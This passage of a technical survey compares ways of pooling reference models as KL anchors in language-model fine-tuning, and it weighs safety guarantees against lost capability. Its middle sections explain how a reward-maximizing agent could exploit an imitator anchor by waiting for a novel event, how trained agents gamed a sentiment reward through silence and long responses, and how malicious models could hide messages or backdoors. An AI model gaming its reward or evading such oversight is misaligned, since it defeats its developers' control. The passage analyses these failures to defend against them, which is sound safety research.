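Ordinary fine-tuning with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, already has two reference points, because it penalizes distance from the initial model and separately limits how far each update can move from the current one. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the penalty and the limit with two reverse KL penalties, weighted $\alpha$ for the initial model $\pi_0$ and $1-\alpha$ for the current model $\pi_t$. By the identity above, the anchor is the rescaled product $\pi_0^{\alpha}\,\pi_t^{1-\alpha}$, a geometric pool that changes during training.

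On a helpfulness task, using both penalties in PPO raised the win rate against the initial model from 80.9% to 88.4%. Their main method, DAR, drops PPO. It samples responses from the current model and fine-tunes on them, giving each response the weight

$$\left(\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi_t(y)}\right)^{\alpha}\exp\!\big(A(y)/\beta\big),$$

where $A(y)$ is the response's reward minus the average reward for that prompt. They fine-tuned the open model Qwen2-7B for summarization, helpfulness and harmlessness, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge. DAR beat the initial model 92.4% of the time on average, and GRPO, the strongest of the other methods, did so 85.2% of the time. Most of the difference came from summarization (98.3% against 83.0%). On harmlessness the two were nearly level, at 85.8% and 85.5%.

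These are good results for the training method, but they say less about pooling, because the current model is not an independent source. It starts as a copy of the initial model and moves toward higher reward in every round. Suppose the reward function stays fixed and each update reaches its exact optimum. Each round keeps a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the reward's accumulated influence on the log-probabilities and adds $1/\beta$, so the coefficient on the reward approaches $1/(\alpha\beta)$. The policy then converges to

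$$\pi_\infty(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\big(r(y)/(\alpha\beta)\big),$$

which is the optimum for the initial model alone with a penalty of $\alpha\beta$ in place of $\beta$. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the anchor to the initial model is in the long run ten times weaker than $\beta$ suggests.

If $\alpha$ is zero, the reward's influence grows without limit. This fits what He and colleagues observed when they varied $\alpha$. Lower values gave better scores and longer responses, but at zero the model exploited the reward by writing needlessly long responses, 8% of which lacked an end marker.

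They also report that DAR earns more reward than its rivals at a given KL divergence. But they measure DAR's divergence from the moving pool. Because the policy is always close to the current model, this divergence can stay small even as the policy drifts far from the initial model. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that DAR preserves more of the initial model's behaviour.

*Path-Space Mirror Descent for On-Policy Reinforcement Learning under the Generalized Schrödinger Bridge* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same algebra in simulated control tasks. It combines a penalty of strength $a$ toward the old policy with one of strength $b$ toward a simple noise process. This gives one penalty of strength $a+b$ toward the geometric pool of the old policy and the noise process, with weights proportional to $a$ and $b$. The strengths $a$ and $b$ don't need to sum to one, because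 their sum only sets the strength of the combined penalty.

### Do the sources gain from being pooled?

A different argument for geometric pooling treats the sources as agents with interests. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes and define its welfare from an outcome as the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. They choose this measure because neural networks learn by maximizing log-probability. If a group's welfare is the weighted sum of its members' welfare, exponentiating and normalizing that sum gives the geometric pool.

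A source gains from a pool $q$ if it would get more welfare on average from the pool's outcomes than from its own. The difference is its welfare gap:

$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}_q[\log p_i] - \mathbb{E}_{p_i}[\log p_i] = H(p_i) - H(q) - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_i).$$

The entropy $H$ measures how spread out a distribution is. A source gains only when the pool's entropy is lower than the source's by more than the divergence between them.

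Lee and colleagues prove that under linear pooling no source can gain unless another loses. The entropy of a mixture is at least the weighted average of its sources' entropies, so the first two terms of the formula can't be positive on average, and the divergences only lower the total.

With just two outcomes, geometric pooling fails as well. If source $i$ gives the first outcome probability $x_i$ and the pool gives it $x$, the welfare gap simplifies to

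$$\Delta_i = (x - x_i)\log\frac{x_i}{1-x_i}.$$

A source therefore gains only if the pool gives the source's more likely outcome a higher probability than the source does. When two sources differ, the pool's probability lies between theirs, so at least one of them loses. Both lose if they differ on which outcome is more likely.

With three or more outcomes, every source can gain under geometric pooling, but for some groups of sources no choice of positive weights achieves this. Sources that differ only slightly from their pool can't all gain either, which is a significant restriction if the sources are similar models fine-tuned from one checkpoint.

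The paper's construction is easy to check with two equally weighted sources. Both usually produce a plain answer, but the first sometimes produces one that flatters the user, and the second sometimes produces one that expresses doubt.

| | Source 1 | Source 2 | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 0.899 | 0.899 | 0.899 | 0.978 |
| Flattering answer | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.0505 | 0.011 |
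| Answer that admits a doubt | 0.001 | 0.100 | 0.0505 | 0.011 |
| Each source's welfare gap | | | −0.228 | +0.129 |

As expected from the theorems, both sources lose under the linear pool and gain under the geometric one. But the second source admits doubts 10% of the time, and the measure counts it as gaining from a pool that does so only 1.1% of the time. This happens because the measure rewards concentration. A source would gain most from a pool that always gave that source's most likely answer. Squaring the linear pool's probabilities and rescaling them would give each source a gain of 0.198, more than the geometric pool does. So the difference between the two pools' results is due in large part to how concentrated the pools are, and it doesn't show that the geometric pool is the best rule, even by this measure.

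The result also depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. If we record only whether an answer is flattering, there are just two outcomes, so when sources favor different ones, the pooled distribution can't favor both.

Lee and colleagues call a pool "strictly unanimous" if every source gains from it. This property is largely unrelated to the unanimity requirements in the first section, which apply when sources agree, either about everything or about the total probability of some set of responses. Strict unanimity requires sources to disagree, because pooling identical sources returns the same distribution and none of them gains. Linear pooling meets both of the earlier requirements but never benefits every source. Geometric pooling sometimes does, although it meets only the weaker requirement, whole-distribution unanimity.

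The sources' gain from pooling doesn't show that the people whose values they represent would gain too. The theory equates what a model is likely to output with what is good for it, but a model may flatter users only because its training rewarded flattery. The appeal to how networks learn doesn't justify equating the two. The log score rewards accurate prediction during training because the text is fixed and the network adjusts its probabilities. The welfare formula instead fixes the source's probabilities and varies the outcomes, so the same score rewards the outcomes to which the source assigns the highest probability. Even if a source represented a population fairly, part of that population could still lose, because Lee and colleagues prove that a source can gain from a pool while one of its components loses.

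They apply the theory to the "Waluigi effect", in which training a model toward a benevolent persona ("Luigi") makes its hostile opposite easier to elicit. If the model is a geometric pool of personas and its overall distribution may change only slightly, a substantial increase in Luigi's weight must be offset, either by more weight on opposing personas or by less on personas similar to Luigi. They caution that these personas are components of a probability model and needn't correspond to anything identifiable inside a real network. A developer pooling separate models sets the weights directly and, by letting the anchor move, can give a well-behaved source more weight without strengthening a bad one.

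### When one source nearly rules an output out

Geometric pooling lets any source veto an output by giving it zero probability. This is the standard objection to the method, but Baccelli and Stewart (2023), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, argue that the veto is a strength in some settings. Suppose two experts start with the same beliefs about four equally likely possibilities, A, B, C and D. One learns that the truth is A or B, and the other that it is B or C. Together they know it is B. The geometric pool gives B probability 1 because at least one expert has ruled out each of the other possibilities, while an equal-weight linear pool gives B only one half.

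Baccelli and Stewart prove that, under certain assumptions, geometric pooling is the only rule that agrees with Bayesian learning in this way. Geometric pooling also satisfies external Bayesianity, which linear pooling does not. The assumptions behind the proof include a shared starting point and private information that is always true. A language model's low probability for a response may come from evidence that the response is bad, but it may also come from a gap in the training data or a habit of concealing errors. The proof also relies on exact zeros to identify what each expert has learned, and language models rarely assign them.

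A near-zero probability from one source can still make a good response very unlikely under the geometric pool. Suppose a model has made an error and can only admit it or conceal it. Two of three equally weighted sources admit it half the time, and the third admits it with probability one in a billion. The linear pool admits the error 33% of the time and the geometric pool only 0.1%.

The usual reply is that weights limit the veto, because each source's probability is raised to the power of its weight. If the developer cut the third source's weight to 5% and split the rest equally, the rate of admission would rise to 26%. But the developer would need to know which source to distrust. A larger group helps even when the developer doesn't know this. With nine candid sources and one that conceals, all weighted equally, the rate is 11%.

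Another remedy is smoothing, which mixes a little of a broader distribution into every source before pooling. The linear pool of the sources is a better choice for this than a uniform distribution over all possible responses, which would be useless because it gives sensible text almost no probability. In the three-source example, replacing 1% of each source with the linear pool raises the rate of admission from 0.1% to 13%. However, smoothing also preserves bad behaviour. If one source plants a vulnerability half the time and the other two do so with probability one in a billion, the same 1% replacement raises the geometric pool's rate from one in a million to 1.4%.

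## The case for passing only what the sources share

Some researchers think an anchor meant for safety should not allow even the 1.4% rate of planted vulnerabilities that smoothing produced in the last example. They argue that the anchor should exclude anything a trustworthy source would never do, however often the other sources do it, and that the model should return nothing if this leaves too few responses.

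*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives the main argument for this view. It considers a developer who trusts certain people to avoid certain actions, trains a model to imitate those people, and uses the imitator as the anchor. The imitator will give some probability to actions the people would never take, and a policy trained to maximize reward can exploit that probability.

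### What an imitator can't rule out

Imitation training makes KL(demonstrator || imitator) small, and fine-tuning keeps KL(policy || imitator) small. The policy can still be far from the demonstrator, because KL divergence has no triangle inequality. Suppose the demonstrator never deletes logs and the imitator deletes them 5% of the time. The demonstrator's divergence from the imitator is 0.05 nats. A policy that copies the imitator has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the demonstrator.

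A better imitator would delete logs less often, so Cohen and colleagues ask what happens with an ideal one. Their imitator considers every computable hypothesis $\nu$ about how the demonstrator behaves and predicts with the average

$$\xi(y) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(y),$$

where the weights $w_\nu$ come from Bayesian updating on the demonstrator's past actions. This is a linear pool whose sources are hypotheses about one demonstrator.

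Any hypothesis $\nu$ that has predicted the demonstrator well has a "twin" that behaves exactly like $\nu$ until some event $E$ first happens, then follows a plan that earns nearly the maximum reward. If $E$ has never happened, the twin has predicted every past action as well as $\nu$ has, so only the prior can favour $\nu$. The prior halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit in the program that computes it, and the twin needs extra code to recognize $E$, calculate the reward and search for a plan. If this code takes $d$ bits, the twin has at least $2^{-d}$ times the weight of $\nu$.

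Every hypothesis has such a twin, so when $E$ happens, the twins hold at least $2^{-d}$ of the total weight. They all predict the same plan $\pi^*$, and therefore

$$\xi(y) \ge 2^{-d}\,\pi^*(y), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\xi) \le d\ln 2.$$

This is the linear pool's limit of $\ln(1/w)$ on the penalty for imitating a source, with the twins' combined weight as $w$. The limit covers everything the agent does after $E$. If the extra code took 1,000 bits (an arbitrary figure), the plan would cost at most 693 nats, which over a million tokens is less than a thousandth of a nat per token. (The code must also specify how close to the maximum the plan should come. Cohen and colleagues find the length of that part harder to interpret.)

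The agent can wait for a suitable event by copying the imitator, which uses none of its KL budget. The event can be as ordinary as the agent's trillionth action, which would be unprecedented and takes very little code to recognize. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet occurred. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

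They don't attribute this problem to KL divergence. If the developer instead capped total variation distance, another common measure of the gap between distributions, only reward-maximizing actions would become more likely, even with a perfect copy of the demonstrator as the anchor.

The theorem concerns an idealized learner that no computer can run, and a finite pool of trained models doesn't contain a twin for every source. Cohen and colleagues reply that the ideal learner is a very careful and open-minded reasoner, so its failure should worry anyone whose models are becoming more careful and open-minded. That worry is reasonable, but a developer can't tell from it how large the effect is in practice.

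### The teacher-student experiment

Cohen and colleagues looked for the effect in Mixtral-8x7B, an open model then close to the state of the art. They trained an agent to play a teacher in conversation with a student. Unmodified Mixtral wrote the student's replies and also served as the anchor. The agent's reward was a classifier's score, from 0 to 1, for the sentiment of each reply. With a fixed penalty coefficient, the agent either found a strategy whose reward far outweighed the penalty or learned nothing. They therefore capped the total KL divergence over each 256-token conversation at 10 or 20 nats.

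The agents allowed 20 nats of KL divergence learned to say nothing. The teacher's silence led to silence from the student, which the classifier scored as neutral, at 0.5, and empty turns are so short that many fit into one conversation. Most of the KL divergence came at the start, because after a few silent turns Mixtral itself predicts more silence, so continuing added little. The agents allowed 10 nats used nearly all of them on the same strategy, with moderate success.

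GPT-3.5-Turbo compared pairs of conversations. It judged the original Mixtral's teacher better than the 10-nat agent's in 84.7% of pairs and better than the 20-nat agent's in 88.7%. It also judged the original more complex or unpredictable in 71.0% of pairs with the 10-nat agent and 96.0% of pairs with the 20-nat agent.

A policy allowed 10 nats of divergence from its anchor can do something in every conversation that the anchor does in only one out of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 of the conversations in Mixtral's training data has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the model but moved more than 10 nats from the people the model imitates, though they didn't measure the agent's distance from those people.

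Doubling the conversation length without raising the total budget halved the divergence allowed per token. Empty replies stayed about as frequent with a total budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. A developer who monitors only the divergence per token could therefore miss the problem.

The experiment is good evidence that a policy can amplify a simple behaviour that its anchor rarely shows for only a small regularization penalty. It doesn't confirm the whole theory, because silence was simple for reasons unrelated to maximizing reward, and the anchor was one model, not a pool. The experiment also dates from 2024 and used a model much weaker than those of 2026. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) has since extended the theory to an agent that hands control to a trusted mentor in novel situations, but it also leaves experiments to later work.

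### The minimum over plausible hypotheses

The proposed remedy comes from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Their imitator ranks its hypotheses by weight. It keeps a hypothesis only if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. For each action, the imitator then uses the smallest probability that any hypothesis in this top set $T$ assigns:

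$$\nu_\alpha(y) = \min_{\nu\in T}\nu(y).$$

These minimums usually add up to less than one, and with the leftover probability the imitator queries the demonstrator for an action. A twin that switches to the reward-maximizing plan is now harmless as long as one hypothesis in the set gives the plan very low probability.

If the true demonstrator $\mu$ is one of the hypotheses and has prior weight $w_\mu$, then with probability at least $1-\alpha/w_\mu$ it never drops out of the top set. For example, if its prior weight is one in a million, setting $\alpha$ to one in a hundred million makes this probability at least 99%.

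As long as $\mu$ is in the set, $\nu_\alpha(y)\le\mu(y)$ for every action, since a minimum can't exceed any of the numbers it covers. Dividing by a smaller number gives a larger ratio, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\nu_\alpha) = \sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\nu_\alpha(y)} \;\ge\; \sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)} = \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu).$$

Any policy within 10 nats of the minimum is therefore within 10 nats of the true demonstrator, whom the developer can't consult on every action. If the demonstrator would never take an action, the minimum gives that action zero probability, and so does every policy with a finite divergence from the minimum.

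The proof also works for a pool of models. Let $m(y)$ be the smallest probability that any source gives response $y$. Since $m(y)\le p_i(y)$ for every source, a cap on $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,m)$ also caps the policy's divergence from every source, so the developer doesn't need to know which source is trustworthy.

In the first section's table, one source gives the disputed response probability 0.5 and the other gives it 0.005. A policy that produces this response half the time diverges from the second source by 1.96 nats but from the linear pool by only 0.14 nats, so a cap of 1 nat on divergence from the pool would allow it. The policy diverges from the minimum by 2.30 nats, so the same cap on divergence from the minimum would forbid it.

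However, a few trained models are a poor substitute for the full set of plausible hypotheses. Cohen and colleagues think an ensemble may be a step in the right direction, but where catastrophic outcomes are possible, they are reluctant to endorse one without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities. No pooling rule can remove a fault that all the sources share, so if every model in the pool has learned that a teacher might stay silent, the minimum still permits silence.

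### Abstention in place of rescaling

The guarantee holds only if nobody rescales the minimum. In the same example, the policy is 1.62 nats from the rescaled minimum pool, so a cap of 1.7 nats would allow it, even though it is 1.96 nats from the more cautious source.

Yet leaving the minimum unrescaled changes nothing if the developer uses the ordinary objective, reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence. Let $\Delta$ be the overlap, which is the total of $m(y)$ over all responses, and let $q=m/\Delta$ be the rescaled pool. Then

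$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,m) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q) + \ln\frac{1}{\Delta}.$$

The last term is the same for every policy that always responds. With a fixed $\beta$, it lowers all their scores equally and does not change which of them is best. The model behaves exactly as if the developer had rescaled the anchor, even if the sources share almost no probability.

The term matters when the budget is a hard cap. With an overlap of one in a thousand, it takes up 6.9 nats of a 10-nat budget and leaves 3.1 for pursuing reward. With an overlap of one in a million, it is 13.8 nats, and no policy that always responds can stay within the budget. The policy therefore needs the option not to act. Cohen and colleagues let it leave some probability unassigned, and ideally it would ask a person for help in those cases. They suggest giving zero reward to any episode that stops early, so that the agent acts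 whenever its budget allows.

### The median and consensus sampling

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* addresses a different problem, in which some models in a group may be malicious and their harmful outputs impossible to recognize. A model could hide a secret message in an image without changing how likely any image is to appear, so inspecting the image would reveal nothing. But the malicious model gives that image a much higher probability than the honest models do, and a pooling rule can use that difference.

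The mean is a poor defence, since one source can raise it as far as that source's weight allows. Kalai and colleagues begin with the median instead. Suppose a majority of the sources are safe, and call this set $S$. The median probability of any response then lies between the smallest and largest probabilities that the safe sources give it. It is therefore no more than the sum of the safe sources' probabilities. Before rescaling, the medians total at least $\Delta_S$, the overlap of the safe sources. Dividing one bound by the other gives, for any set $U$ of unsafe responses,

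$$q_{\mathrm{med}}(U) \le \frac{\sum_{i\in S}p_i(U)}{\Delta_S},$$

where $q_{\mathrm{med}}$ is the rescaled median pool. If two of three sources are safe, each has a one-in-a-million risk, and they overlap by 0.2, the median pool's risk is at most one in 100,000, whatever the third source does. If they overlap by only one in a million, the bound is 2, which is useless for a probability.

Kalai and colleagues treat the median as a warm-up, partly because nobody knows how to sample from it efficiently. This matters less for an anchor, because training under a fixed coefficient needs the anchor's probability only up to a constant factor, and only for responses the policy has already produced. The dependence on overlap is more serious, and their main algorithm removes it from the safety guarantee. The developer chooses $s$, the number of the $k$ sources to treat as safe, and $R$, the maximum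 number of rounds.

1. Pick one of the $k$ sources at random and sample a response from it.
2. Calculate the probability that every source gives this response, and sort these probabilities.
3. Divide the mean of the $s$ smallest by the mean of all $k$. Return the response with a probability equal to this ratio.
4. If the response fails, start another round. After $R$ failed rounds, abstain.

If all the sources find a response equally likely, the ratio is 1 and the algorithm always accepts it. Suppose instead that $k=3$ and $s=2$, and two sources give a response probabilities of one in a billion and three in a billion, while the third gives it two in a million. The ratio is then 0.003.

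Let $g(y)$ be the mean of the $s$ smallest probabilities that the sources assign to $y$. Each round proposes $y$ with probability equal to the mean over all $k$ sources and accepts it with probability equal to the ratio above, so it returns $y$ with probability $g(y)$. The probability of returning $y$ within $R$ rounds is therefore at most $R\,g(y)$. For every response $y$, $g(y)$ is no greater than the mean probability under any $s$ sources, including the $s$ safest, meaning those with the lowest overall risk. Summing over the unsafe responses shows that the algorithm's risk is at most $R$ times the mean risk of the $s$ safest sources.

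This guarantee holds for any definition of "unsafe", so nobody has to specify one. It also limits the hidden messages that unsafe sources can send to at most $\log_2(R+1)$ bits per response. A backdoor can get through only if an attacker plants the same one in more than $k-s$ models. Kalai and colleagues expect less protection against jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training), because some jailbreaks work on many models.

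Overlap still determines how often the algorithm answers. If $G$ is the total of $g(y)$ over all responses, the probability of abstaining is $(1-G)^R$. With three sources, of which two are safe and overlap by 0.2, this is at most $0.9^R$. Bringing it below 1% takes 44 rounds, which also makes the risk bound 44 times the safe sources' mean risk. Kalai and colleagues prove that no method improves on this trade-off. A method that always answers can't guarantee a factor lower than $1/G$, so rescaling must lose some safety when overlap is low.

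The first of two small experiments used random 64-bit strings. One safe source was uniform and the other slightly favoured 1s, while an unsafe source fixed up to 16 secret positions to spell out a message. Each setting had 20,000 trials. The algorithm suppressed longer messages more strongly because safe sources seldom produce them by chance. Extra rounds reduced abstention. For a 16-bit message and five rounds, the guarantee limits the risk of outputting the message to about one in 9,000, compared with about one in three for a uniform mixture.

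The second experiment used the image generator Janus-Pro-7B and 30 prompts. Two sources were ordinary, and the third hid a 20-digit card number in its images. A decoder recovered the number from all 150 of the altered images.

| Method | Abstained | Returned an altered image |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform mixture | 0% | 33% |
| Consensus sampling, 1 round | 37% | 0% |
| 2 rounds | 23% | 0% |
| 3 rounds | 10% | 0% |
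| 4 rounds | 0% | 0% |

Both ordinary sources in this experiment were the same model, so they overlapped completely, and the altered source gave zero probability to any image but its own. That makes $G$ about one half, so the formula predicts abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6%. The observed rates fit these predictions, given only 30 prompts. Kalai and colleagues call the experiment a sanity check. It shows that the algorithm can reject an output that looks harmless, but two separately trained models would overlap much less.

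### From a sampler to an anchor

Consensus sampling works at inference time, involves no training, and requires running all $k$ models for every answer. To build an anchor from it, a developer can use the output distribution of a single round, which assigns probability $g(y)$ to each response $y$ and $1-G$ to abstaining. When $s=1$, $g(y)$ is the unrescaled minimum.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and abstaining earns 0. Under the reverse-KL penalty, the best policy is

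$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{g(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{N}, \qquad N = (1-G)+\sum_y g(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

No reward is negative, so $N$ is at least $(1-G)+G=1$. Hence, for any unsafe set $U$,

$$\pi^*(U) \le e^{1/\beta}\times(\text{mean risk of the } s \text{ safest sources}).$$

The guarantee carries over with $e^{1/\beta}$ in place of $R$ and no overlap term. Without the option to abstain, the same argument gives a bound $1/G$ times larger. The factor $e^{1/\beta}$ is 7.4 at $\beta=0.5$ but about 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$, where the bound is useful only for behaviours that the safe sources almost never show.

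How often the trained model abstains depends on the reward for abstaining. Suppose the sources have $G=0.01$, so the anchor answers 1% of the time, and every answer earns a reward of 1. If abstaining earns 0 and $\beta=0.1$, the trained policy answers 99.6% of the time. If abstaining also earns 1, the policy still answers 1% of the time. The developer therefore has to decide how much less abstaining should earn than a good answer. If that difference is large compared with $\beta$, training can remove most of the anchor's tendency to abstain.

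In the first section's example of admitting an error, the rescaled minimum pool concealed the error 99% of the time. With abstention, the anchor conceals it 50% of the time, admits it 0.5% of the time and otherwise returns nothing. It therefore conceals the error no more often than the honest source does, but it still loses almost all of that source's admissions.

### Doing without abstention

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* proposes a variant that always answers, arguing that returning nothing is unacceptable for ordinary work such as mathematics, programming or medical diagnosis. The variant runs the same $R$ rounds. If they all fail, it keeps up to $s$ of the rejected candidates that came closest to acceptance and returns the one whose $k-s$ highest source probabilities have the largest sum.

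The resulting bound is

$$\text{risk} \le R\,\bar{p}_S(U) + (1-G)^R\,\rho(U),$$

where $\bar{p}_S(U)$ is the mean risk of the safe sources and $\rho(U)$ is the chance that the fallback step returns something unsafe. The second term shrinks quickly as $R$ grows if $G$ is reasonably large. If $G$ is one in a billion and $R$ is 10, the term is practically equal to $\rho(U)$, and the bound gives no protection. Low overlap is exactly when the original algorithm would have abstained.

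In simulations with artificially perturbed distributions as the unsafe models, the variant returned a safe model's response in 82.9% of runs, compared with 20.4% for the original. When the unsafe models colluded, these rates fell to 67.9% and 1.5%. This comparison counts abstentions as failures, and the original abstained in 71.8% of runs without collusion. It returned an unsafe model's response in the remaining 7.8%, compared with 17.1% for the variant. With collusion, the original returned an unsafe model's response in 15.6% of runs and the variant in 32.1%.

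The variant is better for someone who needs an answer every time, and among answered runs, a larger share of its responses than of the original's came from safe models. The original did better if a bad answer is much worse than none. The measure records which model wrote a response, not whether it was harmful, so neither set of figures tests the guarantee about unsafe content.

### Human help, lost capability and low overlap

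Cohen and colleagues cite a 2021 result that the agent's requests for help become rarer over time, in reply to the concern that an agent that keeps asking may not be worth having. The sum of the cubed probabilities of asking is finite, even over an infinite lifetime. In a toy problem with about half a million hypotheses, the imitator learned to recommend restaurants to three fussy clients. It asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client quit. The theorem's bound is far too loose to predict this, because with the toy problem's settings it exceeds $10^{44}$, while the sum can't exceed the number of steps. The theorem also requires the true demonstrator to be among the hypotheses, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda consider infeasible in many settings.

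A harder objection is that these methods give up abilities the sources lack. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* wrote that the plan seems to work only until people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another replied that imitation might extrapolate to new situations just as well as reward does. The response was that people can sensibly reward a cure for malaria even if it involves steps they would never have taken.

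Cohen and colleagues largely concede the point, claiming only a route to performance that is "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman". Ebtekar and Cohen's agent can't distinguish good novelty from bad, so it also misses some harmless actions. They suggest using more capable or adventurous mentors, if formal verification can establish that those mentors are safe. Kalai and colleagues accept that their method may discard the best answer, because a lone brilliant model could also be the malicious one. How much this matters depends on the task. Discarding an unusual proof is a serious loss when a proof checker could have confirmed it, but discarding an unusual piece of security code may be acceptable if nobody can tell whether it is sound.

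The most immediate difficulty is that benign models may share very little probability over long responses. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work on copyright protection that found this even among models trained the same way. Two models might differ only in punctuation, and the differences can build up over a long text. Kalai and colleagues reply that a good model often continues whatever convention the text already uses, which limits the build-up. They also expect more overlap in constrained answers, such as yes-or-no decisions and chemical formulas.

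They also suggest accepting candidates more readily, by multiplying the acceptance probability by $2^L$, capped at 1. This greatly reduces abstention but multiplies the risk bound by $2^L$, or about a thousand for $L=10$. They justify the looser bound by arguing that an attacker who can't see the safe models' probabilities will find it hard to match them.

Their more ambitious proposal is to create overlap by steering all the models toward one canonical distribution for each prompt. A small model, too weak to hide harmful content, could write the answer using hints from larger models, which would then check the result. This might work well where the larger models' contribution fits in a short hint. But much of the safety would then depend on the small model being trustworthy, and a developer with a model that trustworthy could simply use it as the anchor.

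## The case for a single reference

A developer who trusts one model can use it alone as the anchor. Most developers use a single reference anyway, usually the checkpoint from which training starts, and the few direct comparisons with multiple references give them little reason to change. Most of these comparisons come from preference training, which uses pairs of responses with the better one labeled.

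### Preference training with one reference

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on such pairs without a separate reward function. Under the reverse-KL penalty, the optimal policy satisfies $r(y) = \beta\log(\pi(y)/q(y))$ plus a constant, so any policy and anchor together imply a reward. DPO adjusts the policy until the implied reward ranks the pairs as people did. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the loss is $-\log\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ and

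$$z = \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)} - \log\frac{q(y_w)}{q(y_l)}\right).$$

The anchor contributes one number per pair, which measures how strongly it already favours the preferred response. If the policy starts as a copy of the anchor, $z$ starts at zero for every pair.

Using a single reference is still the usual practice. *Search-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Component Query Understanding in Roblox Game Search* (2026) and *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) both use DPO with one frozen reference, loaded from the policy's starting checkpoint.

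### Multi-Reference Preference Optimization

Le, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Reference Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, extended DPO to several references. They considered the summed reverse-KL objective too difficult to solve exactly, and the lower bound they optimized instead follows from the concavity of the logarithm:

$$\sum_i w_i\log\frac{1}{p_i(y)} \;\le\; \log\sum_i\frac{w_i}{p_i(y)}.$$

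The right-hand side is minus the logarithm of the harmonic pool before rescaling. Replacing the left side with the right overstates the penalty, so the new objective is never higher than the original. The new objective's optimum has the usual form, with the harmonic pool as anchor.

The bound is loose when the sources disagree about a long response. Le and colleagues note that models from different families can assign the same text log-probabilities that differ by hundreds of nats. If two equally weighted sources are 100 nats apart, the bound overstates the penalty on that response by 49 nats, and the harmonic pool is almost exactly twice the smaller probability.

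They therefore clip the other references, so that each one's log-probability for a response stays within a fraction $\epsilon$ of the initial model's. The value of $\epsilon$ varies with the response, and at their preferred setting it averages 0.05 over the two responses in a pair. If the initial model gives a response a log-probability of −200, an $\epsilon$ of 0.05 keeps the other references' log-probabilities between −210 and −190.

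The weights also change with each pair. Reference $i$ gets a weight proportional to $|\log p_i(y_w)-\log p_i(y_l)|$, so a larger gap between its two log-probabilities gives it more weight, even if it assigns the higher probability to the rejected response $y_l$.

On three large preference datasets, the method was 3.1 to 4.7 percentage points more accurate than DPO at ranking held-out pairs when Llama-2-7B was the policy and a Mistral model was the second reference. With the roles reversed, the gain was 0.2 to 1.2 points. On one set of prompts, GPT-4o judged the method's answers more helpful than DPO's in 45.0% of comparisons and less helpful in 31.3%. These models were already old by 2026, but the results are still informative because the weaker model gained much more from a stronger second reference than the stronger model gained from a weaker one.

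The accuracy figures probably overstate how well the method works. Le and colleagues rank test pairs by the implied reward, which includes the anchor's log-probabilities, so the second model affects the test scores as well as the policy's training. The helpfulness comparison doesn't have this problem.

Clipping was also necessary. On a small, difficult dataset, DPO with its single reference reached 54% accuracy. Adding the Mistral reference without clipping lowered accuracy to 45%, while adding it with clipping raised accuracy to 61%. The successful anchor was therefore a harmonic pool that stayed close to the policy's starting model.

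The closest test of an alignment property is TruthfulQA, a truthfulness benchmark. With three references instead of one, the Llama policy's score rose from 39.5 to 45.3, the Mistral policy's fell from 53.3 to 51.4, and a Qwen policy's barely changed. Le and colleagues suggest that diverse references should also make a model less likely to exploit errors in the reward, but they don't report testing this.

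### The seven-reference experiment

The strongest evidence for a single reference comes from *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, in which Skyler Wu and Aymen Echarghaoui tried to improve the reference models' weights. They thought it unsound to calculate a pair's weights from the same labelled pair used in the loss, because this encourages overfitting.

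The policy was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The seven references, of up to 14 billion parameters, were the policy's own starting model, two larger Qwen models, and one model each from the Llama, Mistral, Yi and Phi families. The experiments used 5,000 training pairs, 1,000 validation pairs and 1,000 test pairs from each of two public datasets, UltraFeedback and SafeRLHF. Each run made one pass over the training data, with three random seeds for UltraFeedback and five for SafeRLHF.

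They tried four ways of setting the weights:

- **Validation confidence** gives each reference a fixed weight, according to how sharply it distinguishes between the responses in held-out pairs.
- **Validation accuracy** also fixes the weights in advance, according to how often each reference ranks held-out pairs correctly.
- **A sliding window** recalculates the confidence weights at each step from the previous batch of training data.
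- **Thompson sampling** uses one reference per batch and chooses a reference more often if validation accuracy improved after its earlier batches.

The two fixed schemes and the sliding window were each combined with both the harmonic anchor and a simpler loss, which is a weighted average of the separate DPO losses for each reference. Thompson sampling needs no pooling because each batch is ordinary DPO with one reference.

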